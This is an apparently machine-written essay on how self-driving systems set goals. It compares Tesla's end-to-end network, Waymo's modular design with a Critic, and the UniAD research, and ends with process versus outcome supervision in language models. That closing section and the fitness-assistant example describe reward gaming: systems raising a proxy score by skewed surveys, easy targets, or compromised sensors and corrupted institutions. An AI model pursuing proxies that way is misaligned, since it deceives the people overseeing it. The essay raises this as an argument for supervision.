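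In chess, researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers once looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes, but later switched to networks that learn their own features. Econlib's *Learning the bitter lesson in 2026* adds the example of language models, which have improved more reliably with scale than with clever architecture.

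Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents. A list of road users with positions and speeds is very close to what he wanted them to stop building in. George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company comma, applied the lesson to cars in *Where the Bitter Lesson Ends* (2024). He wrote that human DNA contains no reference to traffic cones and that people learn about them from data, so the code of a self-driving car shouldn't mention them either.

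It doesn't follow that people can leave out the goal. In all of Sutton's cases, the goal came from somewhere outside the dispute over methods:

| Case | Built-in knowledge that lost out | Where the goal came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's special structure | The rules, which define checkmate |
| Go | Human knowledge of the game, used to reduce search | The rules, which define who won |
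| Speech | Words, speech sounds, the vocal tract | Records of what speakers actually said |
| Vision | Edges, cylinder-like shapes, hand-made features | Labels that people gave to images |

Self-play works in Go because a short written rule decides every game, and driving has no comparable rule for deciding who drove well. *Experience beats knowledge*, an NUS News report on a talk by Sutton, makes the same division in explaining reinforcement learning, where people don't tell the program which actions to take but do give it rewards to pursue.

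The bitter lesson may still help engineers decide which of a planner's cost terms they need. A penalty for following too closely mostly encodes knowledge about how to avoid crashes, and a learner penalized heavily enough for crashing could work out a sensible gap itself. But a reward for only progress and collision avoidance never teaches it to stop at an empty junction. Designers who accept Sutton's argument can drop terms like the following-distance penalty, but they still have to supply requirements like stopping at an empty junction, either in a reward or through recordings of drivers who stop.

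Cones involve both kinds. A network can learn to recognise a cone without help from a programmer. But people set up the convention that a row of cones closes a lane, and they usually explain it to each other. In *Experience Is More Than Reward*, Deniz makes the related complaint that accounts of learning centred on reward leave out how much people learn from others through language.

### Brooks's reply

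Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, answered Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson* he pointed out that people designed convolutional networks, the standard networks for images at the time, to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Making the network learn this would have multiplied training costs many times over. He also cited a network that mistook a stop sign with some pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he wrote, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. A network can't easily learn this, because the colour of a pixel in the camera depends in a very complicated way on the colour of the object.

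Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that a bigger training set would fix the problem. Somebody has to create the training set and encode in its labels what the system should learn, and in his view this builds in knowledge just as much as writing a module for colour would. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) reports a similar objection from the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson, and notes that researchers also rely heavily on intuition when they choose architectures and training methods.

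Brooks also warned that the method was becoming too expensive to sustain, but cost has held back progress less than he suggested. His point about the displaced work has held up better. Karpathy had said almost the same thing two years earlier, when he wrote that most active development now consists of curating and cleaning labelled data. They agree that the human contribution moves into the data, though Karpathy considered this an advance and Brooks considered it a way of leaving human work uncounted.

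Moving a decision from code into data matters more for some decisions than for others. If a network learns the colour of stop signs from a million labels, engineers can test what it learned against photographs of signs. They can't test whether it has learned to take the right amount of risk to save ten seconds until they decide what the right amount is, and a dataset lets them train the network without deciding.

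### Where the reward should come from

Six years after *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton wrote about where goals come from in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), with David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from what happens in the world. A health assistant could use resting heart rate and sleep duration, and a language tutor could use exam results. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good after they ate it, rather than having an expert judge the recipe beforehand.

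Their list of possible signals is long, and includes profit, likes, energy consumption and pain. Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing just one of them wouldn't give people an assistant they could steer, so they sketch a system with two levels. A neural network with settings φ computes the reward r_φ from signals in the environment and from the user's exchanges with the agent. At the lower level, the agent learns the behaviour that earns the most of this reward:

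π_φ = argmax over π of the expected total of r_φ

At the upper level, the system adjusts φ to increase U(π_φ), the user's feedback on the resulting behaviour. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might begin as a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps, and the system can change the mixture if the user complains of exhaustion.

So Sutton's own later proposal includes a person's stated goal and their reactions to the results. It removes the need to write the reward by hand, but it still depends on U, which is also a proxy. For example, a fitness assistant could earn excellent feedback by setting easy targets and praising the user for meeting them. Silver and Sutton say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and compare their method to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system.

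They are also wary of imitation. They write that an agent trained to reason like people from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and would need contact with the world to find its mistake. This is a good argument about beliefs, but it applies less well to preferences. An experiment can show that a theory of motion is false, but it can't show how gently a car should brake, because that depends on what people like. Human behaviour is an obvious place to look for such preferences, and Tesla based much of its case on it.

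### Why Tesla gave up its separate parts

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, explained the company's design to computer-vision researchers in an October 2025 talk. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) describes one large network that takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla had previously worked on explicit modules because they were much easier to debug. He said the company changed course because "codifying human values is really difficult".

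His first example was braking for an obstacle. Braking too early wastes time, braking too late is uncomfortable, and the right balance depends on the car's speed. This tradeoff seems simple enough that an engineer could try to write it as a cost function.

Let a car travelling at speed v brake steadily to a stop at rate a. Braking takes v/a seconds, while covering the same distance at full speed would take half as long, so the manoeuvre costs v/(2a) seconds. Suppose that each lost second costs w_t and that the penalty for discomfort is w_c × a². The total cost is

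w_t × v/(2a) + w_c × a²

and it is lowest when a³ = w_t v/(4w_c). The car then brakes harder at higher speeds, and twice as hard at eight times the speed. But an engineer could just as reasonably charge for discomfort in every second of braking. The second term then becomes w_c × a² × v/a = w_c × a × v, and the total is lowest when a² = w_t/(2w_c). Speed has dropped out, so the car brakes equally hard at 30 and at 120 km/h.

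Both formulas look sensible, but each implies something about what passengers like that its author may never have considered. Adjusting the weights doesn't remove the difference, because the penalties have different shapes. A network trained on human braking can, in principle, learn whatever relationship between speed and braking the drivers show.

Elluswamy also argued that the interface between perception and planning is poorly defined and loses information, including how uncertain the perception system was. He showed one Tesla waiting for chickens, including a straggler, to cross a road, and another reversing to go around geese that were standing still. In a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, given in February, Elluswamy (2026) asked whether a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector" to tell the two cases apart. He also said that Tesla's approach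 is consistent with the bitter lesson. His remaining reason for using a single network is that it takes a predictable time to compute each command.

The arguments about values and interfaces support different conclusions. If people can't write down how they trade comfort against time, the system should learn the trade-off from data, but a modular system can do this too, and the planners that learned their cost weights from human driving did so. Only the argument that interfaces lose information counts against designed interfaces. Elluswamy tends to present the two arguments together, which makes the case for a single network look stronger than the argument about values alone would.

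### A puddle and an empty lane

Elluswamy's most frequent example is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through the water or briefly enter the oncoming lane to go around it. In the video, the driver's view is clear and nothing is coming, so the car goes around. Elluswamy said explicit cost functions would make this really hard, because engineers normally want to keep a car out of the oncoming lane. In a post on X quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he called such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the thought experiment in which every option does some harm.

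A planner would need at least the following comparison. It should go around if

w_o × t + w_r × R < w_p × P

where t is the time spent in the oncoming lane, R is the risk of a head-on collision, P is the harm done by driving through the puddle, and the weights say how much each of them counts. (Terms that are equal for both manoeuvres cancel.)

Part of R turns out to be quite easy to write. If the manoeuvre takes t seconds, the car moves at v₁ and oncoming traffic moves at up to v₂, then the two can't meet as long as the car can see an empty road for at least

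(v₁ + v₂) × t

metres ahead. At 10 metres per second for the car, 15 for oncoming traffic and four seconds for the manoeuvre, that is 100 metres. An engineer could make this a hard limit, with a margin added. It would also cover the case that Elluswamy raised in February, when no car is visible but something blocks the view. (Vehicles that pull out of a driveway would need a separate check.)

The puddle is harder to handle. The interface has to include puddles and an estimate of their depth, which a camera can't measure directly. The harm depends on the car's speed, since a slower car makes less of a splash, on whether the water hides a pothole, and on whether someone is standing on the pavement next to it. An engineer has to think of each of these factors in advance and add a term for it or change an existing one.

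If the objective doesn't penalize time in the other lane, the weights set the largest risk of a head-on collision that the car will accept to avoid the puddle at w_p × P / w_r. Any positive value is awkward to defend, but at zero the car would never go around. Human drivers routinely accept some risk of this kind without calculating it.

A network that learns from those drivers needs none of these terms. If drivers usually go through shallow water and around deep water, and stay in their lane when a bend hides the road, training rewards the network for doing the same. The recordings also contain information about how drivers weigh one concern against another. Suppose that on clear roads half of all drivers go around a certain kind of puddle when this takes four seconds in the other lane. For the typical driver, that puddle is then about as bad as four seconds on the wrong side of the road,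 a number that nobody had to state and that the drivers themselves probably couldn't give.

The network's behaviour still implies some accepted risk of a head-on collision, but there is no weight that an engineer could look up and question. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, says that a designer facing such dilemmas has to decide "either explicitly or implicitly" what the agent should do, and learning from drivers makes that decision implicit.

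Designers also have to deal with drivers who disagree. Suppose half drive straight through the puddle and half move three metres to the side. A network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average, 1.5 metres, which may put the car partly in the puddle and partly in the oncoming lane. To avoid this, designers can have the network estimate a probability for each manoeuvre, but then they must decide how to use those probabilities, and the drivers' data doesn't settle which policy is better. If 60% of drivers go straight through and every car takes the most common option, every car goes through the puddle. If cars instead choose at random in the same proportions, 40% of them go around.

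The puddle video shows that the network made a sensible choice in one scene that Tesla selected. A better test would vary the scene, by adding a bend that hides the road or a pedestrian at the kerb, and check whether the car chooses differently. Tesla seems able to run such a test, since Elluswamy described a learned simulator that can alter a recorded scene, for instance by making another vehicle cut across the Tesla's path. In his talks, he showed it altering scenes with vehicles and pedestrians, but didn't apply it to the puddle scene.

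Tesla doesn't rely on human drivers for everything either. When someone in the February audience asked whether the simulator penalises collisions, Elluswamy said it does, and that Tesla can use a learned model or explicit collision checks. This fits Karpathy's distinction, because a program can check for collisions but can't easily check whether a puddle was worth a detour. Tesla can therefore write down the goal of avoiding collisions and let the network practise, while it turns to human behaviour for the puddle judgement.

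### Wayve's version

Wayve, a British company, adopted end-to-end learning before Tesla did. Fortune (2025) reports that Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalled meeting Elon Musk when Musk "didn't believe end-to-end learning was going to work". Tesla announced its switch in 2023.

Kendall's case rests less on values than on the variety of the real world. Wayve intends its system to respond to complicated streets as human drivers do, rather than follow rules that might omit those complications. On a ride through London, Kendall told *Fortune* that none of the car's choices of speed or lane "is hand-programmed", and that the car makes them from what it sees, without following a map.

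If that is right, no engineer had to anticipate each London street, which is an advantage for a company that wants to expand to new cities. But Wayve's engineers still decide which driving to train on and what counts as an error, and those decisions can lead to choices that nobody programmed. The statement therefore describes the finished program better than it describes the objective.

### Whose driving it is

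In his post on X, Elluswamy claimed that robots learn human values when they train on records of what people do. His claim assumes that how people drive shows what they value, and that the recorded drivers are the right people to learn from.

Tesla's records come from its customers. Elluswamy estimated that the fleet could provide 500 years of driving every day. That is far more than Tesla can store, and most of it is dull, so the company keeps only a small part. It selects this partly by searching for particular events or scenes, and partly by searching for moments when the driver did something the network hadn't predicted.

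Selecting data this way can change whose habits the network learns. Suppose that 1,000 drivers approach a sudden queue on a motorway. The 900 who are paying attention ease off early, and the other 100 brake hard at the last moment. If the cars save a clip only when someone brakes hard, all the training data for that situation comes from the inattentive 10%. Tesla may well correct for this. In the October talk, Elluswamy said that Tesla looks for the right quality of data, but he explained only how it finds unusual situations, not how it decides that a driver handled one well.

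That decision matters because Tesla doesn't want its cars to drive like all of its customers. In June 2026, Elluswamy told another workshop that the "long tail of humans" are dangerous drivers who do horrible things for no good reason, perhaps for fun. A person or program has to keep their behaviour out of the training data or train it away afterwards, and needs a standard for doing so. Human values then come partly from the recordings and partly from that standard, which Tesla has to specify itself.

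Ordinary drivers also do things they wouldn't defend. Most of those who roll through stop signs would probably not want a law allowing it, and many would object if a car did it outside their child's school. Quartz's *The problem with the trolley problem* argues that developers should train cars to behave in ways society can "approve of and endorse", which is a different target from how drivers behave on average.

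One alternative is to ask people, as the Moral Machine experiment did. This online game collected responses from around the world to dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm someone. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some of its creators suggested that the aggregated answers could be used to automate such decisions. These answers have problems too, because people risk nothing by giving them and most driving involves things like puddles and late braking, not choosing whom to harm. But a survey can at least include people who don't drive.

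A record of driving shows what the driver chose but leaves out what the other people affected wanted, such as the pedestrian who got soaked. The data can also come from the wrong place. In the June talk, Elluswamy said that Tesla had first released its software in China with "literally zero China data", which he offered as proof of how well the network generalises. It may show that the network generalises well at recognising a narrow mountain road. But where customs differ, such as over how close to pass a cyclist or when to give way, the network was applying habits learned from drivers in other countries.

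Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the public should question the engineers who chose a car's objectives, and that those engineers should be open about how their systems learn to trade one value against another. An engineer who wrote a cost function could start by showing the weight on the puddle, while one who trained a single network would have to show which drivers the company recorded, which clips it kept, and why.

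## Training end to end through interfaces that people can read

Engineers can keep an interface that people can read, such as a list of objects, and still let the error in the final plan adjust the parts on both sides of the interface. In 2020, Sadat and colleagues built a planner that worked this way. Waymo's robotaxis now use a version of the design, and General Motors and Bosch promote other versions. People label the things they can name, such as vehicles and lanes, and the system learns the rest from recorded driving or from rewards. It is less clear how well these labels keep their meaning once the final error can change what the system outputs for them.

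### UniAD and its five tasks

The best-known published example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). A later survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls it a conceptual turning point because its designers trained perception and prediction to support planning instead of treating them as independent goals. Newer networks score better, but the UniAD experiments still show how these parts affect each other.

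UniAD first combines images from several cameras into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. One module tracks road users, one maps lanes and crossings, one forecasts where each road user will go, and one predicts which squares of ground will be occupied. A fifth module plans the car's path for the next three seconds.

The modules communicate mainly through queries, which are lists of 256 numbers. Each tracked road user and each piece of the map has one. The network can decode a query into a box or a lane that people can view, but the next module receives the query itself, which can hold more information than the box. One query represents the car itself. It passes through tracking and forecasting, where it interacts with the queries for other road users, and reaches the planner together with a command to turn left, turn right or keep forward. The planner also uses the grid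 directly.

Training minimises the sum

L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occ + L_plan

The first four terms compare the modules' outputs with labels or with what happened next. The planning term is

L_plan = |τ̂ − τ̃|² + 2.5 × Σ ω L_col(τ̂, δ)

where τ̂ is the planned path, τ̃ is the path the human driver took, and L_col measures the overlap between other road users and the car's outline enlarged by δ metres. The weight ω is 1 for the true outline, 0.4 for an extra half metre and 0.1 for an extra metre. Hu and colleagues let the recording define most of good driving, but they wrote down how much a near miss should count. They also wrote a cost that applies after training. It pulls the final path towards the network's plan and pushes it away from squares that the occupancy module expects to be full.

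Someone still has to tune these numbers. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving Supplementary Material*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) show a scene in which the planner was too cautious about an oncoming vehicle in a narrow street, and suggest a smaller collision weight as a possible remedy. They also report freezing the parts that read the images and build the grid, to save memory. The planning error never reached those parts, so the training was end to end only from the grid onwards.

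The team then trained versions with some tasks missing. Both measures come from comparing plans with recorded drives.

| Version | Distance from the driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping and forecasting feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five tasks, connected | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All five tasks, each with a separate output | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

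The version in the bottom row learned all five tasks but did worse than planning alone. Hu and colleagues concluded that the tasks have to be coordinated around planning. Collisions fell sharply when they added occupancy, though some of that drop may be due to the written cost, which needs the occupancy map. In a separate test, that cost reduced collisions at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05% but moved the path slightly further from the human driver's. The team preferred fewer collisions to closer imitation, giving a written goal priority over the recorded driving.

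### Testing the connections again

In the Nvidia-led study *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) took UniAD apart and reached a different conclusion about the connections. They first had to correct the collision test, which treated the car as a box that never turned, used a grid of squares half a metre wide, and ignored pedestrians. That test counted even the recorded human drivers as colliding 0.38% of the time, and evaluators excluded those frames when they scored planners. The false collisions disappeared when the researchers let the box turn and used a finer grid.

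Removing both the link from mapping to forecasting and the written cost applied after training cut UniAD's collision rate on the new test from 0.40% to 0.13%. Weng and colleagues found that this cost often produced zigzag paths near several objects, because the network had never trained with it. Hu and colleagues had found that the same cost helped, so whether it helps seems to depend on the scoring and the rest of the system.

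Weng and colleagues later built a network in which the planner uses the shared grid and no other module's output. In one such network, leaving the occupancy task out of training raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%. Leaving out mapping hardly affected collisions, but the share of planned positions outside the recorded driver's lane rose from 1.20% to 3.03%. Training on map labels therefore helped the planner stay in lane, even though it never received the map. This weakens Hu and colleagues' case for direct connections, and means people can influence driving through labels for an output that the planner doesn't use. After training, engineers can switch those outputs off to save time.

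The team also measured how much worse the planner performs with a fully readable interface. They cut the planner off from the grid and gave it information from one module at a time, either as a readable output or as queries.

| Information for the planner | Collisions with readable output | Collisions with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Motion forecasts | 0.97% | 0.14% |
| Map | 1.22% | 0.20% |
| Occupancy | 1.85% | 0.38% |

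This supports Tesla's and Waymo's claim that hand-designed descriptions lose information. But these results are open-loop averages, which can mislead. A network with no cameras, given only the car's own motion, had a collision rate of 0.20% on the full test, lower than UniAD's. In turns and lane changes, however, its rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.15% for UniAD.

*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) pointed out that UniAD's designers had not demonstrated it in closed loop. Some closed-loop evidence now exists for related designs. In *HiP-AD* (2025), a network that ran perception and planning together did much better in closed loop than a version that ran them in sequence. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that learning perception and planning jointly raised a driving score by 2.8 points.

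*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaced UniAD's imitation of the driver's speed with scores on several criteria. UniAD's driving score fell from 45.12 to 40.50. With the same objective but a new planning module that gave each criterion its own query, the score rose to 59.44. The original planner compressed the whole scene into one query and couldn't supply each criterion with the right evidence. A more detailed objective can therefore make driving worse if the network doesn't represent the criteria separately.

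### Why EMMA stayed a prototype

While others worked on connecting modules, Waymo (2024) published research on a much simpler design. EMMA is a single vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, and Waymo built it on Google's Gemini. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, express the driving task as

trajectory = G(command, past positions, camera video)

where G is the model. It writes the trajectory as text, in the form of a list of coordinates. For this basic version, the only supervision is where the recorded car went next.

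EMMA can also produce output that people can read. Given another prompt, it lists the vehicles around it or traces the lanes it could use. Before it plans, it can write a rationale that describes the scene, the critical objects and their behaviour, and then names one of 12 decisions, such as "Keep speed, then brake." Software generated the rationales used for training. Existing perception and prediction models picked out the objects, Gemini described them, and a simple program worked out the decision from the recorded car's later speed. The decision label therefore mostly describes what the driver did, although the program added a reason, such as a traffic sign, when it could find one. Although EMMA is a single model, it still depended on specialised modules to prepare its training data.

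Hwang and colleagues listed several obstacles to deploying EMMA. It processed at most four frames, so it retained little information about earlier events. It couldn't use lidar or radar, which limited its spatial reasoning. Closed-loop testing needs realistic synthetic images, which take far more computation than the positions of simulated cars. The model was also slow. The team got a faster version to three frames per second, partly by removing the written reasoning. At that rate, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels five metres between frames. The readable outputs usually agreed with the planned trajectory, but nothing guaranteed that they would.

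Dolgov was thinking of architectures like EMMA when he criticised monolithic designs, though he told Understanding AI that such a design "makes it very easy to get started". Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates.

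### Waymo's three modules and its Critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the system the company uses instead, which keeps a Gemini-based model but puts a faster module next to it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) gives more details.

| Component | What it does | What people decide there |
|---|---|---|
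| Sensor fusion encoder | Combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects, attributes and learned vectors | Which objects and attributes the system must represent explicitly |
| Driving vision-language model | Interprets rare and complicated scenes, more slowly | Which driving data and tasks to train it on, in addition to what Gemini learned |
| World decoder | Predicts other road users, produces maps and generates trajectories | Which driving to learn from and what to reward |
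| Simulator | Gives the driving system situations that respond to its actions | Which situations it should practise |
| Critic | Finds poor driving and supplies training signals | What counts as poor driving |

The three modules pass along both learned vectors and explicit objects, and during training the error flows back through all three. Waymo says the explicit objects and road elements let a validation layer check trajectories, make large simulations more efficient, and provide feedback that the company can verify. For example, a program can calculate how close the car came to a cyclist far more easily from their two positions than from camera images.

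The vision-language model handles cases where a list of objects is misleading. If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, the car could drive past based on geometry alone, but the model can signal that it should turn around or take another route. The knowledge that people keep away from burning vehicles comes largely from Gemini's earlier training, so Waymo's engineers don't need to write a term for it, but they also can't look up how strongly it affects the model's output.

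Waymo now seems to define good driving mostly through the Critic, which it has tuned to detect unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. In simulation, the driving system learns from rewards and penalties. The Critic also flags poor driving on the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives to train on, and the Critic checks in simulation whether the fix worked. Neither of Waymo's accounts explains how the Critic weighs comfort against progress, the kind of trade-off that Tesla considers too difficult to write down.

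The Critic has become more important as the source of the data has changed. Waymo once relied heavily on high-quality human driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds that. Human drivers set a standard by how they drove, whereas a car that learns from its own fleet needs someone or something to decide which of the fleet's actions to repeat. If the Critic did not flag slightly late braking, the fleet would keep producing examples of it.

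Waymo acknowledges that without a good Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". The Critic doesn't completely remove this risk, because it comes from the same foundation model as the driving system and the two could miss the same problems. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities, and expert judgement before release, which could catch some of what the Critic misses.

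### GM, Wayve and convergence

General Motors calls its version "Compound AI". *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes shared encoders that feed two modules, one that produces readable tracks and maps and one that generates trajectories. The trajectory module receives both the readable outputs and the learned vectors. Guardrails then enforce physics, drivable space and safety margins on its trajectories.

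GM also uses the readable outputs to calculate rewards in training, such as penalties for collisions and for crossing the road's boundary. This gives people a clear place to write a goal, but the rewards depend on accurate perception. If perception puts the kerb half a metre too far to the right, training can reward the car for driving on the pavement. GM plans to derive all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, from one such system, so a mistake in a reward could spread to all of them. Agarwal claims better safety and faster development but gives no measurements.

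Wayve presents its system as a single network, but Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, noticed that the company's diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system". He found no details of how it works, but Wayve had written in 2024 about an emergency reflex that could use additional sensors. Lee thought this sounded a little like Waymo's sensor fusion module, though he didn't claim they were the same.

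Lee concludes that the companies are converging on end-to-end training with transformers, the kind of network behind language models. He argues that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would closely resemble Tesla's and Wayve's. He expects Wayve to need parts that it can test separately as it moves towards commercial service, if it doesn't have them already. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov also treats the number of modules as a practical matter. He prefers a few large components and says there is "no consensus yet if it should be one component".

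Lee is probably right about the networks. Waymo has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, and Tesla can use explicit collision checks in training. But if Waymo removed the encoder, it would lose speed and accuracy, along with the explicit objects it uses to check trajectories and calculate feedback, unless another part of the network produced those objects. Even if this difference has little effect on everyday driving, it may have a large effect on where people can state a goal.

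### Does the structure hold learning back?

If Tesla and Wayve are right about the bitter lesson, readable modules will eventually limit the system too. Every extra task also requires labels and computing time. Hu and colleagues measured UniAD at 4.2 frames per second with detection alone and 1.8 with all its tasks.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents a network that uses neither UniAD's sub-tasks nor manual 3D labels. It ran 3.4 times as fast as UniAD and reduced the collision rate at three seconds from 0.71% to 0.43%. That comparison used the older kind of scoring that Weng and colleagues criticised, but the network also beat another modular design by 41 points in closed-loop simulation.

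Waymo accepts much of this criticism. It calls its industry's former collection of specialised models "modular spaghetti" and says that relevance should be learned from data instead of set by "brittle human priors". It passes learned vectors alongside the objects, so that the planner isn't limited to the information in the object list. This deals with the loss of information, but the system still needs the extra parts, which are easier to justify for a company that has to check its system than for one that only wants a better average score.

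### What joint training does to a readable interface

Defenders of modules worry about the opposite problem. If planning errors can change perception, the parts are no longer fully separate, and a readable output may stop meaning what its label says. Suppose a pedestrian is 10 metres away. The planner brakes slightly late, so the car would drive better if perception reported 9 metres. If training can change only the reported distance x, it minimises

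(x − 10)² + λ(x − 9)²

and the result is x = (10 + 9λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, perception reports 9.5 metres. The car drives better, but the reported distance now includes some caution. An engineer who tests perception will see an error, and one who installs a better planner will get a car that brakes too early.

This distortion isn't inevitable, because training could also fix the planner or store the caution in the learned vectors. UniAD showed little of it. Tracking accuracy was 0.348 when the team trained tracking alone and 0.358 with all five tasks, while lane mapping fell from 0.305 to 0.302. However, the frozen image encoder may have protected both tasks from distortion.

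Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, told a conference in Vienna that his company keeps perception, fusion and planning as separate blocks but lets training adapt the interfaces between them. junkoyoshidaparis reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that Pillin gave no clear answer when an audience member asked how interpretable those interfaces were. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same writer that people need a layer in the middle that they can "wiretap". Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at AI Sweden, added that a network is more likely to learn shortcuts when it is trained end to end than when each part has its own small task.

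Learned vectors also make it harder to replace one part. A planner trained on one encoder's vectors may not work with another's, even if both encoders produce the same list of objects. Engineers would then have to retrain the planner and test the whole car again, which is some of the work that modules were supposed to avoid.

### What a crash record can show about architecture

Waymo often supports its design with its safety record. In December 2025 it reported well over 100 million driverless miles and a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million miles. If the comparison with human drivers is fair, this is strong evidence that Waymo's whole operation is safe. It is much weaker evidence that three modules are safer than one, because the comparison is with human drivers rather than with a fleet that uses a different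 architecture.

Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't settle it either. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo runs a driverless service in selected cities, whereas Tesla's customers supervise their cars on many kinds of road. Waymo says that several sensors are indispensable and that its maps help in poor visibility and on complicated roads, so by its own account its performance is partly due to them. The effects of the sensors and the architecture are also hard to separate, because the sensor fusion encoder combines lidar data with camera images.

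The architecture also changed over time. junkoyoshidaparis quotes Koopman as saying that a Waymo robotaxi with end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that old safety data still applied would be suspect. He said this before Waymo published its description. Missy Cummings of George Mason University suspected that end-to-end learning was behind videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic, but she was guessing. Neither a few bad turns nor a good record can easily be attributed to the architecture.

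Even a fair comparison would take a long time. Suppose two fleets have identical sensors, maps and roads, and one architecture leads to 20% fewer serious crashes. If the worse fleet has n such crashes, the expected difference is 0.2n, and the difference typically varies by about √(1.8n) by chance. For the expected difference to be at least twice that, n has to be at least 180. If the worse fleet has one serious crash every ten million miles, each fleet would have to drive about 1.8 billion miles.

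Simulation is the more practical way to compare architectures, because engineers can keep everything else the same and repeat dangerous situations as often as they like. Thirumalai's statement that pure end-to-end systems fell short may rest on such tests, but Waymo hasn't given figures to support it. As Axios points out, the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour a company with its head start.

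## Judging the steps or only the result: the same choice in language models

Comparing architectures on the road is slow, and one company's cars differ from another's in too many ways besides architecture. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can use the same model and problems and change only whether they score the final answer or the steps the model writes before it. The theory covered earlier compares how many examples the two methods need. The methods can also reward different behaviour, which is why some researchers see the choice as a safety question.

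### The argument for judging steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for scoring steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They credit the ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

One of their examples is a system that advises a business. With outcome supervision, designers train it on returns, so it learns to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. With process supervision, it learns to propose actions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to help examine them, judges in advance to be good.

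Stuhlmüller and Byun object to judging only the result because people can't write down a long-term goal such as avoiding side effects they would dislike if they understood them. People therefore use a proxy that doesn't fully separate what is good from what seems good, and training rewards anything that raises the proxy score. A weak system may have no better way to raise it than doing the job. A more capable one has more options, and Stuhlmüller and Byun warn that these could eventually include compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

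Suppose designers score the adviser on customer satisfaction. Improving the product raises the score by one point, while surveying only customers who renewed their contracts raises it by three. Training on the score favours the second plan, and designers can't detect the problem from the score alone. A supervisor who has to approve each action would see the survey proposal and could reject it, but only if she understood what it would do. The method therefore relies on steps that people can follow. The benefit is that a plan she can't follow earns no approval, however much it would raise the score.

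Process supervision also works when there is no result to score yet. For example, developers training a system to forecast a policy's effects over 30 years cannot wait that long to score its forecasts. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare process supervision to how engineers judged the James Webb Space Telescope, which they expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

Dividing a system into parts doesn't guarantee that people can understand what each part does. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game develops. But its designers trained all three together to increase reward, so that network need not contain anything a person would recognise as a model of the game. Defenders of modular self-driving cars similarly worry that if joint training can change the interfaces between modules, those interfaces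 may no longer represent anything a person would recognise.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training could almost always improve any single metric, though it soon destroys the separate meaning of the components. They also accept that the history of machine learning favours outcomes (the bitter lesson again), and that structured systems for vision and language had become much worse than end-to-end ones. They hope that an advanced process-based system could preserve itself, because one of its parts would reject any change that blurred the roles of the others, but they considered the race between the two approaches "up in the air". A commenter on the essay asked why the people maintaining such a system would add that rule while under pressure to improve the overall metric. The commenter thought modular systems had a better chance of winning on cost, since many robots could share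 one general vision network.

### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two methods on a natural-language task. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

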